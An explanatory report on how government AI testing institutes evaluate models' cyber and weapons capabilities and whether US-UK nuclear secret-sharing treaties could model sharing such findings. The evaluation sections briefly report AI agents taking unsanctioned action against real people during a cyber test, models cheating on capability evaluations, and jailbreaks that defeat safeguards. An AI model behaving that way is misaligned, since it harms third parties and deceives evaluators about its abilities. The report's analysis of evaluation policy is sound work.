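# Bilateral agreements for sharing classified information as models for exchanging AI evaluation findings between governments

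## What AI testing institutes find, and why governments would share it in secret

An AI testing institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, chiefly to learn whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. The institutes have published much of what they learn. A smaller part would help attackers as much as defenders, and a government that wants to tell an ally about it needs a way to share it without losing control of it. Allied states made such arrangements for information about nuclear weapons and intercepted communications in the 1940s and 1950s, and used them for decades. Whether the same terms would suit findings about AI depends first on what those findings are.

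### The institutes

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI is a research organisation within the science department, with over 100 technical staff, and its mission includes "sharing findings with allies". When it founded the institute, the UK government promised in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* to provide evidence that other countries could also use to build their rules.

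The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It had been renamed again by 12 October 2026, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed news of a plan to move three of its senior officials. NIST publishes its official mandate under the third name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Most of the companies whose models need testing are nevertheless in the United States.

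Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

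### One finding, and how much of it is public

A developer first gives the institute access to a model, often before release (pre-deployment testing). CAISI said in May 2026 that developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The evaluators write tasks for the model and choose an elicitation method, meaning the prompts, tools and training that bring out the most it can do. Then they run the model repeatedly and score the attempts.

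In April 2026 AISI did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model had succeeded at expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The harder test was "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and scores were still rising at that limit.

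The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it a way in. The measured success rate is also imprecise, because 3 successes in 10 attempts fit a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60% by a standard formula, the Wilson interval. A month later, a newer version of the model completed the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to an AISI post quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. That change alone could be luck, since the two intervals overlap. The newer version also solved a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because its predecessor had failed to solve that network.

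AISI published all of this, as it had dozens of other findings by late October 2026. One of those described a failure at AISI itself, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guide for evaluators, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (from ISED, Canada's innovation department), makes transparency the default and names three things to withhold: datasets with dangerous content, lessons from adversarial testing that would help an attacker, and test questions that future models might train on. Withholding test questions protects the test and has little to do with public danger. The guide also allows evaluators to give "trusted actors", including governments, more than they give the public, "under appropriate controls", which it does not define.

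The US government moved away from publishing AI assessments during 2026. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put a new executive order into effect, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A few assessments of Chinese models still came out, including one of Kimi K3 that CAISI wrote jointly with AISI in July, but by November AP was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Because the reported instruction covered model assessments in general, it is weak evidence that any particular finding was too dangerous to publish. The case for secrecy has to rest on what the findings contain.

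### What there is to share

An evaluation involves at least seven kinds of material, and a leak of one can cost far more than a leak of another.

The worst loss would be the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copied them could run the model indefinitely and work on removing its safeguards. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that stolen weights would help rival states catch up with the leading companies and make misuse by other groups more likely. An ally rarely needs the weights, though, because it can run most tests through supervised access, which the developer can switch off. This access lets the ally form a second opinion based on its own knowledge. AISI argued in 2024 that state evaluators can add value in this way, by bringing national-security information into a test.

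Test tasks are generally less dangerous, though a question-and-answer set on making a weapon is hazardous to read. A simulated office network poses little such hazard, but it loses its value as a test if developers train models on it. An ally that receives the tasks can repeat the experiment on the same model, or test the next model without spending months building its own network.

The benefit of sharing elicitation methods is hard to separate from the danger. An ally without them may test the same model, get a lower score and conclude that there is nothing to worry about, while a criminal who has them can get the same performance from any copy of the model he can access. Thurnherr puts detailed evaluation methods in a "gray area", for institutes to decide on case by case. The sensitive part is the exact method that worked on a particular model. General advice can be published, as in the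 Network's July 2026 guidance, which explains step by step how to improve elicitation.

Detailed results are the logs of what the model did in each attempt. For a cyber test, they amount to a worked example of an attack, and before the model's release they may also expose a company's trade secrets. Allies have good reason to want the logs, because they can't tell from a score alone whether the model did the task or found a way around it. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Allies also can't tell from a score of "3 of 10" which step stopped the other seven attempts, which is what someone defending a network would most like to know.

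A summary result gives officials the main finding in a sentence, such as "this model can take over a small network unaided." It teaches an attacker little about method, but it can point rivals towards a line of research they had not thought promising. If it leaks before the model's release, it can also harm the developer and weaken the developer's trust in the institute. Thurnherr therefore ranks pre-deployment results as "high trust" information until release and as "gray area" afterwards, even though their content stays the same.

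A summary mainly serves to warn the ally, so its value depends on how early it arrives. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* describes a voluntary scheme in which American companies give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, so even a result shared immediately would put an ally only a few weeks ahead of the public. Findings about closed models can give a longer warning of what open-weight models, which anyone can download, will soon be able to do. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap holds, a government that takes six months to clear a finding for an ally will deliver it at about the time a model with the same ability becomes free to download.

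Findings about safeguard weaknesses go out of date the fastest. A jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests so that a model stops refusing them, works until the developer fixes it, and if the method leaks before then, anyone can use it. The Canadian guide would let evaluators send jailbreak methods securely to the developer, who can fix the fault, or to governments in the Network, which could then protect their own systems and check whether other models have the same weakness.

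Mitigations, meaning repairs and defensive measures, do the least harm if they leak, and an ally can use them the same day. After the Mythos Preview test, AISI publicly gave quite ordinary advice to install security updates, control access and keep logs. A leak is more harmful when a repair is specific enough to reveal the vulnerability it fixes.

Sharing also saves work, which matters given CAISI's budget. But Thurnherr cautions that some duplication is useful in a young field, because institutes that all use the same method will miss the same problems. She also notes that companies may stop volunteering secrets if governments share them too widely, which would leave governments with less to share. By default, she would keep "high trust" material, which includes access to unreleased models, from the Network, but she might still share it bilaterally with specific trusted allies, the kind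 of case for which pairs of governments have secret-sharing agreements.

### The legal vocabulary

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked secret because its release would damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it, and leaking it is generally a crime. The one exception to formal marking in American law is Restricted Data, which covers nuclear weapons and materials and is secret by default under the Atomic Energy Act. A company's trade secrets have weaker protection, through contracts and promises of confidence. Much evaluation material falls under this weaker protection, since CAISI's mandate includes leading "unclassified evaluations".

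The US government is keeping more of its AI testing secret. According to CyberScoop, the June 2026 order required several agencies, including the National Security Agency, to develop classified benchmarks for advanced hacking ability. The government finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). An ally that wants to see a classified benchmark will need a channel for classified information, even if the benchmark's questions are harmless.

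Two rules govern most such channels. Originator control means that whoever supplies a secret decides who else may receive it. The third-party rule applies this between states, so a state that receives a secret may not pass it to another state without the supplier's consent. Suppose AISI gave CAISI an unpatched jailbreak. Under originator control, CAISI would have to ask AISI before showing it to an American weapons laboratory. The third-party rule would also require the United States to ask Britain before telling Japan, even though all three countries belong to the Network.

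Several kinds of document can contain these rules. A treaty binds states under international law and may provide for the exchange of secrets, specifying which ones and on what conditions. (American domestic law uses "treaty" more narrowly, for agreements made with the Senate's consent.) A general security agreement is a treaty that requires two governments to protect each other's classified information but doesn't require them to share any. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) states what the parties intend to do and is normally not binding. Agreements between testing institutes have mostly been of this informal kind.

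### Why the nuclear and signals agreements are the natural precedents

Governments often share intelligence with each other, but usually only the conclusions and not the methods. Two lasting agreements between the United States and Britain went further. The 1958 Agreement for Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes, signed on 3 July, made it possible to exchange information on the design of nuclear weapons. The 1946 UKUSA agreement covered communications intelligence, including codebreaking techniques as well as decoded messages. It is the basis of the Five Eyes alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and four of those five countries are now also members of the Network.

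Those exchanges resemble AI testing in that they involved sharing methods. A weapon design or a codebreaking technique, like an elicitation method, lets the recipient check a result and build on it, but a thief could use it in the same way. In both fields, each country had its own specialists who could judge what the other sent. The comparison is weakest on ownership. The US and British governments controlled the secrets they traded, but Anthropic owns Mythos Preview, and an agreement between two governments does not by itself oblige a company to let either of them test its next model.

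## How the United States cut Britain off from nuclear research and partly reopened the exchange, 1943 to 1957

The 1958 agreement was the second arrangement under which the United States and Britain shared nuclear secrets. The first dated from the war and worked for less than three years. British governments then spent twelve years trying to restore it.

### The wartime promises

Britain led early research on the atomic bomb. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists advising the government, concluded that a bomb was feasible and might be ready before the war ended. Britain passed the findings to Washington, and in October President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a coordinated or even joint effort. Prime Minister Winston Churchill did not reply until December, and the projects stayed separate. By mid-1942 the American project had overtaken the British one. Sir John Anderson, the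 minister responsible for the British work, warned Churchill that this work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should trade it for a merger while it still had value. But Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had already decided they no longer needed British help. In December 1942 Roosevelt agreed to give Britain only the information it could use during the war. Britain retaliated by keeping its scientists at home, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether.

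Churchill got the exchange restored by appealing to Roosevelt in person. The two leaders signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, to use it against others only with each other's consent, and to tell third parties nothing about it "except by mutual consent", an early third-party rule. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain would get from atomic energy after the war.

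The agreement allowed less exchange as the subject came closer to production. Members of a new Combined Policy Committee (three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian) could discuss everything with each other and with their immediate technical advisers. Scientists could share research fully with colleagues working on the same part of the project. The committee would approve exchanges on the design and running of large plants case by case, if they would help finish the bomb sooner. A country that wanted its own programme after the war would need that industrial knowledge. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, used the agreement's loose wording to keep information compartmentalised. The joint British-Canadian laboratory in Montreal could have data from American research reactors, but not from the reactors that produced plutonium, and it could have no information on plutonium's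 chemistry.

The two governments did apply the consent clause. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that on 4 July a British field marshal gave his government's agreement to using the bomb against Japan.

Roosevelt and Churchill had extended the bargain in September 1944, in an aide-mémoire (a short note) of their talks at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home. It provided for "full collaboration" on military and commercial uses after Japan's defeat, "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". American officials misfiled their copy and for a time did not understand British references to it.

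Congress did not know about either document. The two leaders had made the promises themselves, about a project whose existence was secret, and neither text went to the Senate. The treaty record, UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), lists only the two signatures and shows that the agreement took effect the same day. Telling Congress would also have meant defending a British veto over an American weapon. The congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy first heard a summary in May 1947, although Soviet military intelligence had received details of the 1943 agreement from an agent sixteen days after it was signed.

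### From refusal to prohibition

On 16 November 1945 Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, who had succeeded Roosevelt and Churchill, signed a memorandum with the Canadian prime minister calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. They had not agreed on what those words meant, and a later State Department memorandum, Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes the dispute that followed. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own wartime project for the joint one and was entitled to information that would help it resume that work. Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant helping Britain build a plutonium plant.

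The Americans had two further objections. The United Nations Charter required states to register their treaties, and a new atomic pact could have embarrassed the United States while it was negotiating in the UN for international control of the bomb. The Americans also worried about putting plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. The committee's talks broke down in the spring of 1946.

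Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor, Brien McMahon, on 1 August 1946. The act put atomic energy under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the category of Restricted Data, which applied no matter who had produced the information and so included work to which British scientists had contributed. The maximum penalty under the act was death. Because the act made no exception for wartime partners, American officials could no longer honour the Quebec or Hyde Park promises without breaking the law.

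The Truman administration refused to share nuclear information with Britain before Congress passed the McMahon Act, which often gets the whole blame for the break. Arneson reports that by April 1946 the British were already complaining that they were not receiving the information they needed. Congress had not heard of the wartime promises when it passed the Act, which took away the administration's power to reverse its refusal.

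Britain went ahead alone. A secret cabinet committee under Attlee decided to build reactors at Windscale to make plutonium and a plant at Capenhurst to enrich uranium, and in January 1947 ministers decided to make a bomb. Britain tested it off the Australian coast in October 1952. The ambition probably predated the loss of American help. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, found the idea of an independent deterrent "already well entrenched" by the time of the Quebec Agreement. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* gives the motives as fear of the Soviet Union, distrust of the United States and a wish to remain a great power. On that evidence, the American refusal made the British bomb slower and more expensive to build, but also increased the distrust that was one of the reasons for building it.

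### What Britain could get for its uranium

Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans needed. Under an interim deal of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally. Britain's share piled up unused while the American programme ran short, and Washington reopened talks in late 1947.

The result was a modus vivendi, an informal working arrangement dated 7 January 1948, which the parties recorded as a minute of the Combined Policy Committee. Robert Lovett's *Statement by the Under Secretary of State* (1948), a draft of his testimony to the Joint Committee, called this form convenient because it was neither a treaty needing the Senate's approval nor one of the "mysterious under-cover arrangements" of the war. Britain lost its veto over the bomb, and the United States would receive all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years and could draw on most of the British stockpile.

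In return, Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, including health and safety, radioisotopes, the basic properties of nuclear materials, the detection of distant nuclear explosions and the design of some kinds of reactor, but not bomb design. Information could be released only if doing so would promote the national security of the United States, and Lovett told Congress that the arrangement seemed "heavily loaded in our favor". He had reason to exaggerate because he was trying to persuade sceptics, but the committee's next minutes support his claim. The US State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948) show the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, in July, thanking the British for how much they had told visiting American scientists about reactors, while work on detecting explosions had not begun.

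Atomic intelligence, though neglected, may have been the most important area of cooperation in the end. Michael Goodman, a historian of the subject, calls the modus vivendi "the greatest single event" in the two countries' cooperation on atomic intelligence, because everything later grew out of it. Britain learned little that would help it build a weapon, but the two governments kept a lawful channel open for monitoring the Soviet nuclear programme.

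The arrangement also left a problem about who owned which information, because originator control works easily only when each secret has one originator. It required "due prior consultation" before either side told another country anything classified about atomic energy, a weaker condition than the consent the Quebec Agreement had required. A British letter of April 1954, in the Wilson Center's archive, argued that the clause was out of date. Nearly all such information had come from the joint project in 1948, but by 1954 Britain had discovered a great deal for itself, in areas it had never discussed with its partners, and saw less reason to consult them about it.

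The public could not judge these agreements. Churchill read out the Quebec Agreement in the House of Commons in April 1954. Later that month, according to Hansard (1954), the record of parliamentary debates, he had still not asked the American and Canadian governments for permission to publish the 1948 arrangement.

### Klaus Fuchs

In late 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, the American, British and Canadian governments discussed a much fuller partnership. Under one plan, which the US Defense Department supported, Britain would have sent its plutonium to America to be made into weapons. Then in January 1950 Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, which ended the talks. Fuchs was a German-born physicist who had worked on the British project in Birmingham and then on the bomb at Los Alamos as a member of the British team.

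The Fuchs case destroyed the argument for lifting the American ban, since any congressman could now say that sharing with Britain meant sharing with Moscow. Fuchs had not caused the ban, which was already more than three years old, and he had stolen some of his most valuable material inside the United States while the exchange was open. Donald Maclean, whom the July 1948 minutes list among the Combined Policy Committee's secretaries, was also a Soviet agent and fled to Moscow in 1951. Even so, cooperation on atomic intelligence seems to have continued largely undisturbed. The two governments apparently still trusted each other with findings about Soviet bombs, even though the Americans would not discuss the design of their own.

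### The 1955 agreement

Congress loosened the law in 1954. A new Atomic Energy Act let the president authorise the Defense Department to give allies some Restricted Data, and Britain signed an agreement on those terms in Washington on 15 June 1955. The text is in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement for Co-operation regarding Atomic Information for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1955). It defines what the United States could pass on as Restricted Data "which is permitted to be communicated" under the 1954 Act, along with some information on military use that officials had moved out of that category. Each government would supply what it judged necessary for three purposes:

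- "the development of defence plans";
- "the training of personnel in the employment of and defence against atomic weapons";
- "the evaluation of the capabilities of potential enemies" in using such weapons.

The act barred the sharing of information about the design and manufacture of weapons. An ally could learn a bomb's external characteristics, such as "size, weight and shape, yields and effects", and how to deliver it. Even those facts could be shared only if the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department jointly judged that they would reveal nothing important about the design or fabrication of the nuclear components. British planners could use such data to work out how an aircraft might carry an American bomb and what the bomb would do to a target, but British scientists would learn almost nothing about how it worked. For an AI model, the equivalent would be a summary of its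 capabilities that omits the method used to elicit them.

The controls were stricter than the wartime ones. The recipient could use the information only for defence plans in the two countries' mutual interest, and the supplier could specify which categories of people could see it. The recipient could pass information to a third country only with express permission, and only if the supplier had already given that country the same information. Formally, the agreement could end only if both governments consented. But this time the British had agreed in writing that American transfers must also comply with "any subsequent applicable United States legislation", so Congress could stop the exchange again, as it had in 1946.

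### Sputnik or the British hydrogen bomb?

Three years later the United States agreed to share weapon designs. One explanation is that Britain had earned this by building its own hydrogen bombs. Another is that the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik on 4 October 1957 frightened American leaders into pooling resources with their allies.

The first explanation has to account for 1952, when Britain's first atomic test changed very little. The United States was already working on the hydrogen bomb and tested one within weeks. *The British Nuclear Program and the United States* (Barry, 2017), a student paper that draws on the historian Lorna Arnold, quotes a congressman's response to the idea of an exchange with Britain: "We would be trading a horse for a rabbit". If that view was common, Britain needed not only a bomb but also knowledge that the Americans would want.

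The dates suggest that Sputnik was the trigger. Macmillan, by then prime minister, wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower within a week of the launch. On 25 October the two issued a Declaration of Common Purpose in Washington, in which Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test, Grapple X, cannot have prompted that promise because it took place two weeks later, on 8 November. Britain had tested two thermonuclear devices in May and June, but their yields were disappointing, at about 0.3 and 0.2 megatons, and some historians have dismissed those tests as a bluff.

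Eisenhower thought the McMahon Act a mistake even before Sputnik. In January 1956 his attorney general ruled that the government could lawfully negotiate to give Britain information on submarine propulsion, and in March 1957 Eisenhower met Macmillan in Bermuda to mend relations after the Suez crisis. Scientists, officers and intelligence officials on both sides had wanted a closer exchange for years, and Sputnik made it much easier for them to ask Congress for one.

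Even then, Eisenhower held some information back. He told Macmillan on 24 October that about four applications were so secret that few people in his own government knew of them, and that he would share these only if the Soviets already had them. He thought the Soviets knew about two of them. This was a sensible test, since telling an ally what the enemy already knows adds little risk.

The British also had reason to hide their failures. A reactor at Windscale caught fire on 10 October, the same week that Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower. The historian Jan Melissen reads Macmillan's diary as showing that he played down the accident because he feared Congress would learn the details and refuse to change the law. A government seeking an ally's secrets may therefore be least candid about its own safety while the ally is deciding whether to trust it.

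Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in the summer of 1958. According to Hansard, Macmillan told the Commons that the change had made it possible to negotiate the 1958 agreement, which would replace the 1955 agreement and cover information needed to improve weapon design. The amendment limited design information to an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Sputnik alarmed every American ally, but only Britain met this condition, so Sputnik cannot explain it. By the time Congress acted, Britain had followed Grapple X with another successful test in April 1958 and had more to offer in return.

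Barry credits both the British hydrogen bomb and the Soviet advances. The sequence of events suggests that Sputnik best explains why Eisenhower went to Congress when he did, while Britain's own work allowed Congress to permit sharing weapon designs with Britain without opening them to the rest of the alliance. Congress required an ally to show that it could build nuclear weapons without American designs before the United States could share any, and Britain met that test largely because the McMahon Act had left it to work alone.

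## The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, article by article

Britain and the United States signed the 1958 agreement in Washington on 3 July, the day after a change in American law permitted it. It took effect on 4 August and, after many amendments, is still in force. Britain registered it with the United Nations in March 1959, so anyone can read its twelve articles in the United Nations Treaty Series (*Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy*, 1959). The public text omits a technical annex. In 1995 a British minister told Parliament that the annex was classified and that he had no plans to publish it (Hansard, 1995).

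The two governments note in the preamble that both "have made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", which was the condition Congress had set for sharing weapon designs.

### Who decides what the ally receives

Article I sets two conditions that apply to the rest of the agreement. Both countries must be taking part in an international defence arrangement and making "substantial and material contributions" to it. The government that supplies a secret must also determine that doing so "will promote and will not constitute an unreasonable risk to its defense and security".

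The contributions are to the common defence, so Britain does not have to supply as many secrets as it receives. In practice the arrangement is NATO. When President Joe Biden sent an amendment to Congress in 2024, he cited Britain's commitment of nuclear forces to NATO as a reason to keep helping it (White House, *Amendment to the Agreement between the United States of America*, 2024). The article opens with "While", so the condition applies continuously. If Britain stopped contributing to the common defence, the American duty to share would lapse without anyone cancelling the agreement.

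The supplying government alone judges whether a risk is unreasonable, and the agreement sets no standard for that judgment. But "unreasonable" implies that some risk is acceptable. After the Fuchs case, no American official could have certified that sharing information with the British carried no risk.

Article II commits the two governments to exchanging information and has two parts. Part A covers classified information that they have "jointly determined to be necessary" for any of five purposes. Three of these, on defence plans, training and enemy capabilities, come from the 1955 agreement. The two new purposes are developing delivery systems that suit the weapons they carry and working on military reactors.

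Part B covers "other classified information concerning atomic weapons", including the design secrets that the 1955 agreement had excluded. A government must share this information if it decides, "after consultation with the other Party", that doing so is necessary to improve the recipient's ability to design, develop and make weapons.

Parts A and B differ in who decides whether the recipient needs the information. If British planners want to know the yield of an American bomb so that they can write a joint war plan, the two governments decide together under part A whether the planners need the figure. Once they agree that the planners do, the United States "will communicate" it, subject to the risk test in Article I. If British designers want to know how the Americans made a warhead smaller, part B requires the Americans to hear the British case but lets them alone decide whether Britain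 needs the answer.

A supplier determined to refuse can do so under either part, by withholding its agreement under part A or by invoking Article I. But part A gives the recipient a formal say, so a refusal leaves the two governments in open disagreement over a judgement they were supposed to make together. Under part B, the recipient can complain only that the supplier did not consult it. The agreement therefore gives the supplier the most control over the material that would do the most harm if it leaked.

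Part B also puts some pressure on the recipient to be candid. American officials cannot judge whether information would improve a British weapon unless they know how good the weapon already is, so Britain has to reveal the state of its own work, including its failures, to make its case.

In Article III, the United States promised to "authorize" a "person" to sell Britain one complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, along with the classified information needed to design, build and operate it. Article XI defines "person" to include corporations. The US government therefore agreed to let a company sell the plant on terms the government found acceptable, but did not agree to make one sell. No other article comes as close to the problem of AI models, where a company owns what the ally wants. Britain also had to indemnify the United States for any damage the plant caused after it left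 American territory.

### What the recipient may do with it

Article IV makes the recipient responsible for how it uses what it receives. The supplier "does not warrant the accuracy or completeness" of the information or its suitability for any particular use. If British engineers built a component from a faulty American drawing, Britain would have no claim for the cost. The clause makes it easier to pass on early or doubtful results, since the supplier cannot be liable for them. It also means the exchange is safe only for a country whose experts can check what it receives.

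Under Article V, each government cooperates "in accordance with its applicable laws", so domestic law takes precedence over the promise to share. The wording does not distinguish present laws from future ones, so Congress presumably kept the power it had under the 1955 agreement to stop the exchange. American law also makes the agreement necessary. According to a 2004 British government memorandum published by the Acronym Institute, without the agreement "the US Government cannot share nuclear technology or transfer materials to the UK".

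Article V also forbids either side to transfer atomic weapons, and it limits the use of shared information to preparing or carrying out "defense plans in the mutual interests of the two countries", unless they agree on a civil use. Britain therefore could not use American military reactor data in a power station without American agreement. Read strictly, the clause would also have stopped Britain from using American information to plan an operation that the United States opposed, as it had opposed the Suez expedition of 1956.

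From the start, Article II let the two sides share information to help assess an enemy's weapons, but Article V let them use it only for defence plans. The UK government's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2015), which the two sides signed in July 2014, added "the evaluation of potential enemy capabilities" to the permitted uses.

Article VI requires each side to give the other's secrets "full security protection" under the two countries' existing security arrangements and its own laws. Neither side may ever let its standards fall below those the arrangements required when the agreement took effect in August 1958. A government that had tightened its rules could therefore relax them later, provided they still met the 1958 standards.

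The same article requires classified information to travel through agreed channels and bars the recipient from giving it to unauthorised people. The supplier also has originator control, since it may "specify the categories of persons who may have access" and impose any other limit on distribution that it thinks necessary. For example, the United States could give Britain a fact about a warhead on condition that only warhead designers saw it. The submarine crew carrying the weapon could not then see it, even with the right clearance.

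Article VII, the third-party rule, confirms that both countries remain free to cooperate on defence with anyone else. But neither may pass on what the other has supplied to any state or international organisation unless the supplier has given permission or has told the recipient that it has already given that third party the same information. If the United States had given the same data to Britain and France, and had told Britain so, British and French officers could discuss the data without asking Washington each time. Britain could not rely on its own knowledge or on a French assurance, because the exception requires notice from the supplier.

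The rule was looser than the 1955 agreement's, which had required both permission and prior disclosure. It also covered only information "made available by the other Party", so Britain could share its own discoveries with anyone. This resolved much of the old complaint about the duty to consult under the 1948 arrangement.

Article VIII requires the two governments to maintain "agreed classification policies" and consult each other about them. Otherwise, one could declassify a subject that the other still kept secret, and then lawfully publish the other's secrets. The definition of classified information helps to prevent this because it covers anything classified as Confidential or higher under either country's law. The definition originally excluded sensitive material that neither government had classified.

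### Who owns an invention made with a shared secret

Article IX divides the rights in an invention by territory. Suppose a British government laboratory uses an American secret to invent a better detonator. Britain must assign the American patent rights to the United States but keeps a free licence to use the detonator there for government purposes and mutual defence. Britain owns the invention everywhere else, but the US government may use it free of charge for the same kinds of purpose. The same terms apply in reverse, and both governments give up any claim to compensation.

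These terms apply to inventions that belong to the government or to a body it owns or controls. They don't apply when a private contractor keeps the rights to its own work, unless the invention is mainly useful for producing nuclear material or atomic energy and relies on secret information not yet released for civil use. In that case, the recipient government must acquire enough of the rights to pass them on. Nobody may apply for a patent on a secret invention except under procedures that both governments have agreed.

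### The 1959 amendment

The 1958 agreement covered information and one submarine reactor, with nuclear material provided only as fuel for the submarine. It did not cover weapon parts. In May 1959, according to Hansard, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan announced that Britain would now be able to buy "component parts of atomic weapons and weapons systems, other than the actual warheads", and that nuclear materials could move in both directions. The UK government's *Amendment to the Agreement* (1959) gives the terms, which took effect on 20 July after Congress had sixty days to consider them.

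The amendment added Article III bis. Under it, the United States would supply non-nuclear parts to improve Britain's training and readiness, nuclear material for military reactors, and nuclear and other material for weapons. As in part B, the United States would consult Britain and then decide for itself whether Britain needed the weapons material. Britain would supply nuclear material and equipment in return. All these transfers were to happen "prior to December 31, 1969", in quantities and on terms that the two governments would settle separately.

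Plutonium supplied by one country is hard to keep apart from plutonium already in the other's stock. The recipient could therefore use mixed material for other purposes, provided it kept an equivalent amount for the agreed purpose. This remedy does not work for information, because a scientist who has learned something from an ally cannot set aside an equivalent amount of knowledge.

The amendment also tightened the third-party rule. Even with permission, Britain could now pass an American secret to another state only after the United States confirmed that it had met all the requirements of American law for giving that state the secret directly. An administration could no longer use Britain to share information that Congress had forbidden it to share directly. The exception for information already supplied to the third state remained.

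### What used to expire every ten years

Only Article III bis of the agreement, on parts and materials, had an expiry date, but accounts often treat the whole agreement as a ten-year pact. *US-UK nuclear weapons collaboration under the Mutual Defence Agreement* (Chamberlain, Butler and Andrews, 2004), for example, wrongly states that without renewal the agreement would "fall on 31 December 2004".

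A British minister had said so ten years earlier, writing in a letter in Hansard's *Mutual defence agreement* that "the main part of the Agreement is not time-limited" and that Article III bis needed periodic extension. Amendments extending it came into force in 1969, 1970, 1975, 1980, 1984 and 1994, so the ten-year interval dates only from the 1980s. Further extensions kept the article in force until the end of 2014 and then until the end of 2024. Officials have encouraged the mistake with loose wording. The Ministry of Defence's *USA* (2025), a minister's written answer, calls the latest amendment a "renewal of the 1958 Mutual Defense Agreement".

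Under Article XII, the agreement as a whole continues until both sides agree to end it, but either side can end Article II alone. In 1958, a side could do this only with a year's notice, and only after ten years or at the end of any five-year term after that, so the earliest possible date was August 1968. The 1959 amendment moved that date to 31 December 1969. The fixed dates had disappeared by 2014. The current wording, in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' unofficial compilation, *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, lets either side end Article II at any time on one year's notice.

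| | 1958 text | After the 1959 amendment | After the 2014 amendment | Since November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II (information) | Either side can end it on a year's notice, after ten years and then every five | Same, but first possible date is 31 December 1969 | Either side can end it on a year's notice, at any time | No change |
| Article III bis (parts and materials) | Did not exist | Expires 31 December 1969 | Expires 31 December 2024 | No expiry date |
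| The other articles | End only if both sides agree | No change | No change | No change |

If Article III bis had lapsed, Britain would have lost the treaty's provision for American enriched uranium and weapon parts, but the two countries could still have exchanged designs under Article II. If either government ended Article II, they would stop exchanging information, but both would still have to follow the articles on secrecy, use and third parties for everything they had already learned, because neither can end those articles alone.

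The year's notice required for termination gives a recipient less security than it seems to, because a supplier that finds an unreasonable risk under Article I can stop sending information the same day without terminating the agreement.

### The 2024 amendment

The two governments signed the latest amendment on 25 July 2024, and it took effect on 14 November. The UK government's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024) deletes the expiry date from III bis, so no part of the agreement now has an expiry date. Malcolm Chalmers, a British defence analyst, welcomed this in RUSI's *US and UK plan indefinite extension of nuclear weapons co-operation pact* (2024), because a future American administration could not use renewal "as leverage". Such an administration could still threaten to give notice under Article II, but that would take a deliberate step, whereas III bis would have lapsed if Washington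 had done nothing.

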